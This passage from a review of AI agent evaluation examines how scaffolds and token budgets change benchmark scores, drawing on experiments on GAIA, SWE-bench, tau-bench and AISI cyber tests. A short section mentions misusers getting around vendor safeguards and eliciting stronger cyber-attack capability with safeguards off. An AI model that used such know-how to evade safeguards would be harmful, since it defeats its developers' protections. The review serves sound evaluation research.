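Testers could also give every model the same tuning effort instead of the same settings. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried the same three learning rates on every model and kept whichever worked best on separate validation data, so the same procedure could give different models different learning rates. A tester of agents could similarly try the same set of scaffolds on each model, using the same number of tuning tasks, then score each model with its best scaffold on new tasks. This would take more testing than a single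 locked scaffold, and someone would still have to choose which scaffolds to include.

### Testing what people buy

Customers usually use a model through a product such as Claude Code, in which the vendor has matched the tools and instructions to the model, and rarely in a researcher's minimal scaffold. On the product view, customers pay partly for that engineering, so a test that removes it measures something they rarely use. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that better scaffolds are real gains for users, but insist that a comparison of models has to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

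Benchmark scores may also miss differences that customers notice. In *Lecture 12*, Lambert recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal headline scores. By using the models, people found differences in areas such as usability and behaviour over long tasks. In interviews that Koyejo describes, practitioners everywhere used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy roles often thought the benchmarks were inadequate for substantive decisions.

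Buyers need to know how reliable an agent is, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of testing, alongside accuracy. Suppose two agents each average 70% on ten tasks. The first always solves the same seven, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. The first solves 70% of the tasks in all five of five runs, but the second can be expected to do so for only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of them. The first agent's owner can give the three hard tasks to a person, but the second agent's owner doesn't know which runs to check.

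The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, which they measured by running each task five times
- robustness, which testers measure by rewording instructions, changing data formats and causing faults such as timeouts
- predictability, meaning whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which covers how often the agent breaks rules set in advance and how much harm results.

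They applied these measures to 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when the same request was worded differently. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily across new models, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may do better.

Their comment doesn't say whether to test a common scaffold or the vendor's own, but the vendor's own is the obvious choice for a buyer because the scaffold's retries, error handling and permission checks affect reliability. The standard a product must meet also depends on how the customer will use it. In the comment's example, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not otherwise.

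### What a product score leaves out about misuse

A product score is weak evidence of what a determined misuser could build. The vendor's safeguards may make the model refuse a dangerous task, which counts as a failure on the test. A misuser might get around the safeguards, or take an openly released model and write a better scaffold for it. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows shows how much a specialised scaffold could once add.

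Supporters of product testing can answer that the test was never meant to settle that question. It still gives useful information about misuse, because if the product really succeeds at a dangerous task, customers can already use it for that task. A low score is much less informative. On the lower-bound view, testers who get a low score need a separate run with strong elicitation, and they should not present the product score as a substitute.

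### Same scoring, different prompts

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers a rule that accommodates both views by separating how answers are scored from how the model produces them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Otherwise, a gap between two models' scores might come from the grading. Prompts and settings may depend on the purpose of the test. For example, a tester who wants to find out what a model is capable of should use a prompt that works for that model.

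The Network wrote this rule for automated tests of models and largely leaves agent tests to other guides. The rule extends naturally to scaffolds, because they help produce the answer, as prompts and settings do. A tester who adapts any of these should record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

A grader can be biased even when it is the same for every model. Hardt's essay notes that language models are biased in their own favour when they act as judges, so a judge from one developer may favour that developer's model even if it marks every answer under the same instructions. The Network advises checking judges against human marks on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges. The number of attempts must also match.

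Tracking progress over several years requires keeping some test conditions fixed while changing others. An old scaffold may hold back new models, but replacing it makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones. Testers can connect the two sets of scores by running an older model in the new scaffold. If the older model scored 50% in the old scaffold and scores 60% in the new one, and a newer model scores 70% in the new one, then 10 points of the 20-point gain came from the scaffold and 10 from the newer model.

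Koyejo warns against reusing a score for a different purpose without new evidence. For each purpose, the table lists suitable conditions and the claim they can support.

| Purpose | Test conditions | Claim the tester may make |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | One disclosed scaffold, chosen in advance; the same budget, in a stated unit; the same grader and number of attempts; a second scaffold if affordable | "A beats B in scaffold X at this budget." A broader claim needs the order to hold in several scaffolds. |
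| Buying a product | The product as sold, with its version and date; the buyer's own kind of task; repeated runs and reworded requests | "This version completes 70% of such tasks on average, and 50% of them in all five runs." |
| Judging misuse risk | The strongest elicitation that a plausible attacker could manage; results with safeguards on and off; repeated attempts where an attacker could retry | "The model can do at least this much." A low score alone does not show that the model is safe. |
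| Tracking progress | The same tasks and grader over time; an older model rerun whenever the scaffold changes | "In the same scaffold, the newer model scores ten points higher." |

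## How much the scaffold changes the score

The arguments for locking the scaffold and for testing the finished product both hold only if scaffolds change scores enough to matter. In published comparisons, switching scaffolds changed one model's score by less than one percentage point and another's by nearly 48. Some of these differences are due to chance, and much of the rest depends on which models and scaffolds the testers chose.

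### Comparisons from leaderboards

The largest figures come from leaderboards that list the same model with more than one scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected several.

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffolds | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent; a general-purpose scaffold | 68%; 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium reasoning | The same two | 46%; 12% |
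| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent; the developer's own | 58.6%; 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | The leaderboard's common scaffold; Claude Code | 45.9%; 55.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | GPT-5.4 | Before and after automated tuning of the scaffold | 69.7%; 77.0% |

The 48-point gap was for an older model, o4-mini, on the first of these benchmarks. Epoch AI reports smaller gaps on the full SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

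These gaps are too large to be due to chance. On 50 tasks, the difference between 68% and 34% is about 3.6 standard errors. The 9.5-point difference for Opus 4.5 is about as large in standard errors, if both scores come from the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

Leaderboards are still a poor guide to the typical effect. Different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, and people are less likely to publicise a comparison that found no difference. SWE-agent is also built specifically to repair software, while the scaffold it is compared with in the first two rows has to handle every kind of task. Those rows show how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower a score, which is probably more than the difference between two good scaffolds.

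### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in each of three scaffolds on the same tasks. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants. Its questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data.

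The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, then judges the answer and can send it back for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it, with no step for revising the plan.

These are the Level 2 scores. The figures in brackets leave out runs that a software fault cut short, which the main figures count as failures.

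| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) | 20 points (26) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) | 10 (22) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) | 14 (28) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

Starace's headline result is the 28-point gap for Opus, but that figure leaves out runs ended by a fault. The fault ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap halves to 14 points. The true figure probably lies in between. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed old web results from a long conversation, and long conversations probably come from harder questions, so leaving these runs out makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are.

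The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Any gap between ReAct and either of the others, including the 28-point gap, therefore combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. Only three of the ten comparisons (five models at two levels) show a difference larger than the noise. Haiku scored at least 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater at both levels, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-executor on Level 2. For Opus, the difference on Level 2 was four points or less, which is within noise. This is good evidence that the choice between these scaffolds affects some models' scores a lot, and that the better choice depends on the model.

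GPT-5.5's six-point gap is also unremarkable. With errors as large as this experiment's, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would differ by about four points by chance alone. No two scaffolds differed significantly for GPT-5.5.

Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning mode off to keep costs down. A model that can't think at length before acting may gain more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

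In the Level 2 run records, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with nine for planner-actor-rater and six for planner-executor. When a tool returned an error partway through, ReAct reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-executor. Either a rater that catches mistakes or the clumsier browser could explain this difference.

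### A 27-point swing on 15 tasks

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 15 retail tasks from tau-bench, the test of customer-service agents. They used all four of the benchmark's scaffolds, with one attempt per task. GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 67% in the scaffold that uses its standard tool-calling format and 40% in the ReAct scaffold.

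That 27-point swing is a difference of four tasks. When the researchers reran one of their twelve combinations unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks. No model did significantly better with its best scaffold than with its worst, and the researchers present the figures only as estimates.

The ReAct scaffold came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last all three times in about one experiment in 16, ignoring ties. This suggests that ReAct may be worse than the others, but testing on a few hundred tasks instead of 15 would give much better evidence.

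The same paper has a more striking example from ComtradeBench, the researchers' own benchmark. The agent has to download trade records from a server that sends errors and duplicates, then hand in a clean set. In the original scaffold, ordinary code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models, from Claude Fable 5 to Llama 3.3 70B, handed in identical files. On the public leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Claude and Kimi scored 97.5.

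Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then gave those jobs to the models and compared the files they produced with the true records. On a task with duplicates, which each model attempted five times, Fable 5, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.0. GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama fell to zero. Llama could fetch most of the records but submitted an empty file when it had to write them out itself. A scaffold that does all of these jobs therefore hides the differences between models, and switching to one that does none of them can lower a weak model's score from 1.0 to zero.

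### Two programming experiments with opposite results

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in three scaffolds they built. The minimal scaffold passed raw error messages to the model and never retried a failed tool. The improved one shortened old context, simplified the tools and retried failures. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

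| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model scored between 8.5 and 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one. The gains appeared in both runs, so they are probably real for these tasks. The models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart within any one scaffold, which is too little to rank them with confidence on 100 tasks. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

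Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, their repaired, 642-task version of SWE-bench Pro. They ran three newer open models in mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line, and in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
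| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3's score differences between scaffolds are within noise. Kimi K3's 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode is statistically significant but small, and part of it arose because a mismatch between two copies of Node crashed the grader on five of Kimi's runs in Pi and two in OpenCode. Only Inkling, the weakest of the three models, shows a sizeable effect, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other scaffolds.

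The scaffold affected token use more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3, however, used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. GPT-5.4 used about half as many tokens in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' improved scaffold as in their minimal one, and solved slightly more tasks.

Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task. They reran attempts that hit the time limit or crashed without passing, but never reran a pass. This can raise scores a little and may hide some of the difference between scaffolds.

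### Why the two experiments disagree

Dan and colleagues report that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a single run succeeds, and the model explained only 2.7%. Most of the variance comes from the difficulty of the task (32%) and from variation between runs (65%). Both largely average out in a benchmark score, so the 0.3% is compatible with a ratio of 7.8.

A fairer comparison splits the variance in each experiment's published average scores between the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. This calculation gives the following results.

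| Experiment | Range of model averages | Range of scaffold averages | Share due to model | Share due to scaffold | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 57–59% | 53–63% | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, tau-bench | 57–67% | 47–69% | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 89–97% | 92–95% | 80% | 9% | 11% |
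| Starace, GAIA Level 2, all runs | 32–79% | 57–66% | 89% | 4% | 7% |

These shares include chance variation, which is large for tau-bench, but the table still explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because they were almost level on a coding leaderboard, at 44.6 to 45.4 points, so the model's share was bound to be tiny. Starace's models ranged more widely, from Haiku to GPT-5.5, and the scaffold's share was 4%, even though changing the scaffold moved some models' scores by 14 to 20 points. Whether the scaffold matters more than the model therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are tested, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to the ones they used.

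The scaffolds also differed more in some comparisons than in others. A minimal scaffold with no retries is a weak starting point, and switching to a full one adds several features at once. Mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, by contrast, are finished tools that people use, so their makers have presumably already fixed the worst faults.

Differences also look smaller when scores are high. Between Pi and OpenCode, Kimi K3's failures fell from 26 tasks to 15, which raised its odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a factor of about 1.8. For a model that solves half its tasks, the same change in odds would raise the score from 50% to 64%. GLM-5.1's 13-point gain in the other experiment raised its odds by a factor of 1.7. Measured by odds, one of the "small" effects is therefore as large as one of the "large" ones, although the comparison rests on a difference of only 11 tasks.

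GLM-5.3's steady scores are harder to explain this way, because it had room to improve on the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. It solved 43, 44 and 44 of them in the three scaffolds, while Inkling solved 29 in mini-SWE-agent, 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. Some models seem to perform about equally well in any of these scaffolds.

### Safety benchmarks

The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. In *Safety under scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models in four set-ups on safety benchmarks, with a sample of 62,808. According to Starace's summary, the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

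The effect of a scaffold on the score can easily be confused with the effect of question format. If a scaffold rewrites a multiple-choice question to require a free-text answer, the score may change because of the new format alone. A fair comparison of scaffolds therefore requires keeping the format fixed.

This result is compatible with large effects on GAIA or SWE-bench, because a scaffold can help a model much more when it has to search, run programs and recover from errors over dozens of steps than when it only has to choose an answer. Small effects on safety benchmarks therefore don't show that scaffolds matter little in tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, which involve long tasks with tools.

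### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds, which gives nine ways to compare a pair of models across a pair of scaffolds. The models' order reversed in six of the nine. In each reversal, the lead was 2.5 points or less in at least one scaffold, and Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold by only one success in 200 runs. The experiment shows that the ranking of these models was unsettled, but not that the scaffolds caused the reversals.

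On SWE-Bench Pro V2, there are two reversals out of nine, both because GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by four tasks in Pi. On GAIA Level 2, there are two out of 30, or six if the faulty runs are left out. Without those runs, Opus goes from third place in ReAct to first in planner-actor-rater. GPT-5.5's lead of about 20 points over Opus in ReAct is clear, but Opus's six-point lead in planner-actor-rater is within noise.

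Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the question with far more data: nearly 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define an inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two scaffolds agree about the same models on the same n tasks:

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + I + e/n).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models being good at different tasks, I is the variance from models suiting one scaffold better than another, and e is the remaining noise. A ρ of 1 means the scaffolds agree perfectly. As n grows, ρ approaches M/(M + I), so a longer test can't make up for a strong interaction between model and scaffold.

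The reliability estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. If model scores follow a normal distribution, two scaffolds put about 55% of model pairs in the same order at a reliability of 0.15, barely better than chance, and about 82% at 0.85.

Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in just one. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds. But the intervals for the two extremes don't overlap, so changing the scaffold seems to alter model rankings much more on some benchmarks than on others.

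Hardy and colleagues also separate the ranking of models from the ranking of systems, meaning models together with their scaffolds. System rankings were very reliable on every benchmark, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. On Online-Mind2Web, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helps more, raising the projected reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

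*Efficient benchmarking of AI agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found more stable rankings. According to Starace's summary, the study covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of absolute scores got worse when the scaffold changed, but the rank order stayed stable. This agrees with Hardy and colleagues' finding on CORE-Bench Hard but not with the Online-Mind2Web results. Part of the difference may come from what is being ranked, since complete agents are much easier to rank than the models inside them. A wide field also makes the ranking more stable, because most pairs are far apart and keep their order even when close rivals swap places.

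Changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when the ranking of models stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A model may therefore get the same score with two scaffolds but solve different tasks with each. That makes little difference to a leaderboard, but it matters to a tester worried about one specific attack.

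### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Scaffolds may matter less over time. According to a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the models themselves. A scaffold that supplies those things has less to add to such models.

Some evidence suggests that scaffolds matter less for newer, stronger models. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows dates from 2024. A 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62% with more. In 2026, the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 changed by less than two points. On ComtradeBench, the older and weaker models scored far lower without the scaffold's help, while the stronger ones scored about the same. But these comparisons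 use different tasks and different scaffolds, and scores near 100% leave no room for a large gain.

Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and tested this directly. Within the Claude family, with the faulty runs left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on Level 1 fell as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the gap didn't fall overall. If the faulty runs count as failures, Sonnet has the smallest gap at both levels.

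One explanation is that Opus had little left to gain on Level 1, where it scored over 80% in every scaffold, but much more to gain on the harder questions. Another is that a strong model has more unused ability for a good scaffold to bring out. We can't tell from Starace's data which is right. None of these experiments tested several generations of models in the same scaffolds, and comparing three models of different sizes is a weak substitute.

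Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them. This shows that developers still find scaffolds worth the effort, though it is weak evidence of how many points scaffolds add.

The effect may well shrink on any fixed benchmark and return each time testers move to harder tasks. This is a guess, though it would fit the GAIA results. As a simple check for a single model, Starace suggests running the benchmark in one alternative scaffold to see whether the score changes. The check will be most informative on tasks that the model solves about half the time, and it needs far more than 15 of them.

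## How much the compute budget changes the score

After choosing a scaffold, a tester still has to decide how much compute each model may use. If the budget is too small, some runs stop before the model reaches a solution, and the tester records them as failures.

Testers can use extra compute in series or in parallel. In series, the model gets one long run, in which it can explore, notice mistakes and repair them. In parallel, it gets several shorter, independent runs and receives credit if any of them succeeds. If a task takes about 20 million tokens to solve, one run of that length may succeed, while twenty runs of 1 million tokens will all stop too soon. Parallel runs can work better on short questions. If the model answers a question correctly one time in five, twenty separate tries give a 99% chance of at least one right answer, but in a single long run the model may just repeat its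 first mistake.

### Budgets from thousands to millions of tokens

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models in one simple scaffold. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten runs per task. In five, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it gave no feedback. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. When the context grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so the run could continue. A run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

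The table shows the average gain in score from raising the compute budget above the level published tests usually allow. Where those budgets vary, the baseline is the largest one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
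| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is shaky, because with 12 tasks a single one is worth eight points, and the gain varied widely between models.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are misleading for a different reason, which is that the table measures them from the top of the usual range of limits. Published TerminalBench results use time limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and the table starts from the longest. Similarly, some testers stop SWE-Bench Pro after 50 turns, which is about 473,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, starts from a lower budget. Raising the budget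 from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. These are presumably relative increases, since the paper's average gain on that exam was only 12 percentage points over a wider range of budgets. Most of the benefit on the software tasks therefore comes between 1 million tokens and the top of the usual range, and testers with tight limits miss it.

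The scoring also favours large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, so scores could never fall as the budget grew. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A hacker gets that kind of feedback from the target computer, but someone asking a difficult chemistry question usually doesn't.

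### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that split the same total budget. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted an answer as a success if it beat the median score. The gain was about three percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and six on TerminalBench. On those three, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget reached several million tokens, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

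The two large gains probably overstate what splitting the budget adds. Most failed runs on these benchmarks ended because the model repeated itself, well before the budget ran out, so ten runs probably used more compute than one. The HealthBench figure also relies on marks from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. In a check against two stronger models, its mark was off by more than 0.2, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, for about a third of the answers. Its marks were too high about as often as too low, so the errors cancel in an average. McFadyen and colleagues' argument that such errors cancel out doesn't hold when one pass in ten is enough, because ten tries give the model ten chances to be marked too high.

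### Where extra compute adds little

All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, and an allowance about 600 times larger added almost nothing to their scores. But the models used little of that allowance, because at least 99.5% of runs ended when the model kept giving the same answer. The models had no tools for this benchmark, and AISI explains the result by arguing that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether a different scaffold or a better grader would reveal further gains.

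Beyond a certain point, extra tokens often used to add little to a model's score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that most models of that time levelled off far below their token limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found a similar pattern for two unnamed models, which achieved most of their successes with less than 2.5 million tokens and progressed much more slowly after 150,000.

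Extra time can lower an agent's score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshifts, which astronomers use to measure the distance of galaxies. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For agents with no extra information about the task, the score fell from −0.43 with a short time budget to −0.71 with a long one, apparently because they went further with a wrong approach. For agents with some information, it rose from −0.61 to −0.38.

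*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that higher token use does not bring higher success on programming tasks. This is weaker evidence against large budgets than it looks, because hard tasks take more tokens and also fail more often. Runs that use many tokens can therefore have a low success rate even if cutting them short would lower it further.

### Cyber tests and the longest tasks

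The strongest evidence for large budgets comes from computer security. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

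With that pattern, further gains require much larger token budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also plotted scores against budget for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, using data from earlier AISI tests, including one by Folkerts and colleagues. Of five models, three were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one, though its average was short of full marks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack, and no model it tested did so with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI has since tested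 models on harder networks. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke into the hardest one in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that the tokens needed rose with the time a skilled human would take. Exactly how fast they rose is unclear. AISI describes tokens as roughly proportional to human time or rising a little more slowly, but also gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so proportional growth would give hundreds of thousands at most. AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

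The same effect makes progress look slower. Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and the cap is 2.5 million tokens. An old model can handle one-hour tasks and a new one eight-hour tasks. Under the cap, the new model runs out of tokens on any task longer than 2.5 hours, so the measured task length doubles only 1.3 times when it should double three times.

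AISI found that on its cyber tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, using a longer period, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If the larger budget made that trend 60% steeper too, the horizon would double every 2.9 months.

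Both ends of the 2-to-14-hour range are rough. AISI calculated the low-budget horizon by counting successes that came after 2.5 million tokens as failures. An agent that knows its budget is small might work differently and do better, as METR notes in a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents. The high end is rough because there were too few hard tasks. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon, according to another AISI post that METR quotes. The direction of the effect is still convincing because it also appears in the raw success rates.

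### Publishing the whole curve

AISI wants testers to publish capability curves so readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the score is at best a lower bound.

The average score can rise smoothly with the token budget even when success on single tasks changes abruptly. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The model's chance of solving the task is therefore low up to some budget and then climbs steeply. If the budgets needed for different tasks are spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets the model solve about the same number of new tasks, and the average score rises in a straight line on that scale.

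AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget". It would find this by checking whether the model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped growing with more compute. A low score at that budget would suggest a weak model rather than too little compute. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach only if at least two runs solved it, which guards against flukes.

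AISI hasn't yet set a numerical rule. McFadyen and colleagues use one for average scores that could serve as a start. With y(B) as the score at budget B, they calculate the slope at the limit as

[y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

and treat the curve as nearly flat if this is below one point per tenfold increase. A score that rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 60.5% at 10 million has a slope of 0.5/0.301, or 1.7 points, so it is still rising. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

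Some curves may still be rising at the largest budget a tester can run. There is then no minimum informative budget, and the tester can only publish the curve with its final slope and call the last score a lower bound. A flat stretch doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. If a benchmark has no tasks that need between 10 million and 100 million tokens, its curve will be flat there for every model. A poor scaffold can also flatten the curve, for example by losing track of earlier work. Newer models tend to make better use of long runs, so testers would have to look for the minimum again with each release.

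### METR's alternatives to a single score

METR's review covers many ways to summarise how performance relates to spending, and mostly avoids recommending one. Four of them are most relevant to how the compute budget changes the score.

| Metric | Definition | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The score each agent reaches with the same budget | Scores are still climbing at that budget |
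| Score at plateau | The score once further spending adds very little | The curve never levels off |
| Spending at fixed score | The smallest budget that reaches a chosen score | Some agents never reach the score |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human with the same money | Agents win at every budget, or the two curves are almost parallel |

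A reader can work out the first three from a capability curve, which is a strong argument for publishing one. If a tester publishes only the score at 10 million tokens, readers can't see how the model scores at the budget they care about. A low fixed budget has one legitimate use, which is to distinguish between models that would all get nearly perfect scores with more compute.

Measuring the expenditure horizon also requires a curve for humans. METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then let AI agents spend more than $10,000 and found horizons of between $0 and $3,000. At the top of that range, the agents stopped beating human labour after an improvement of about 1.2%.

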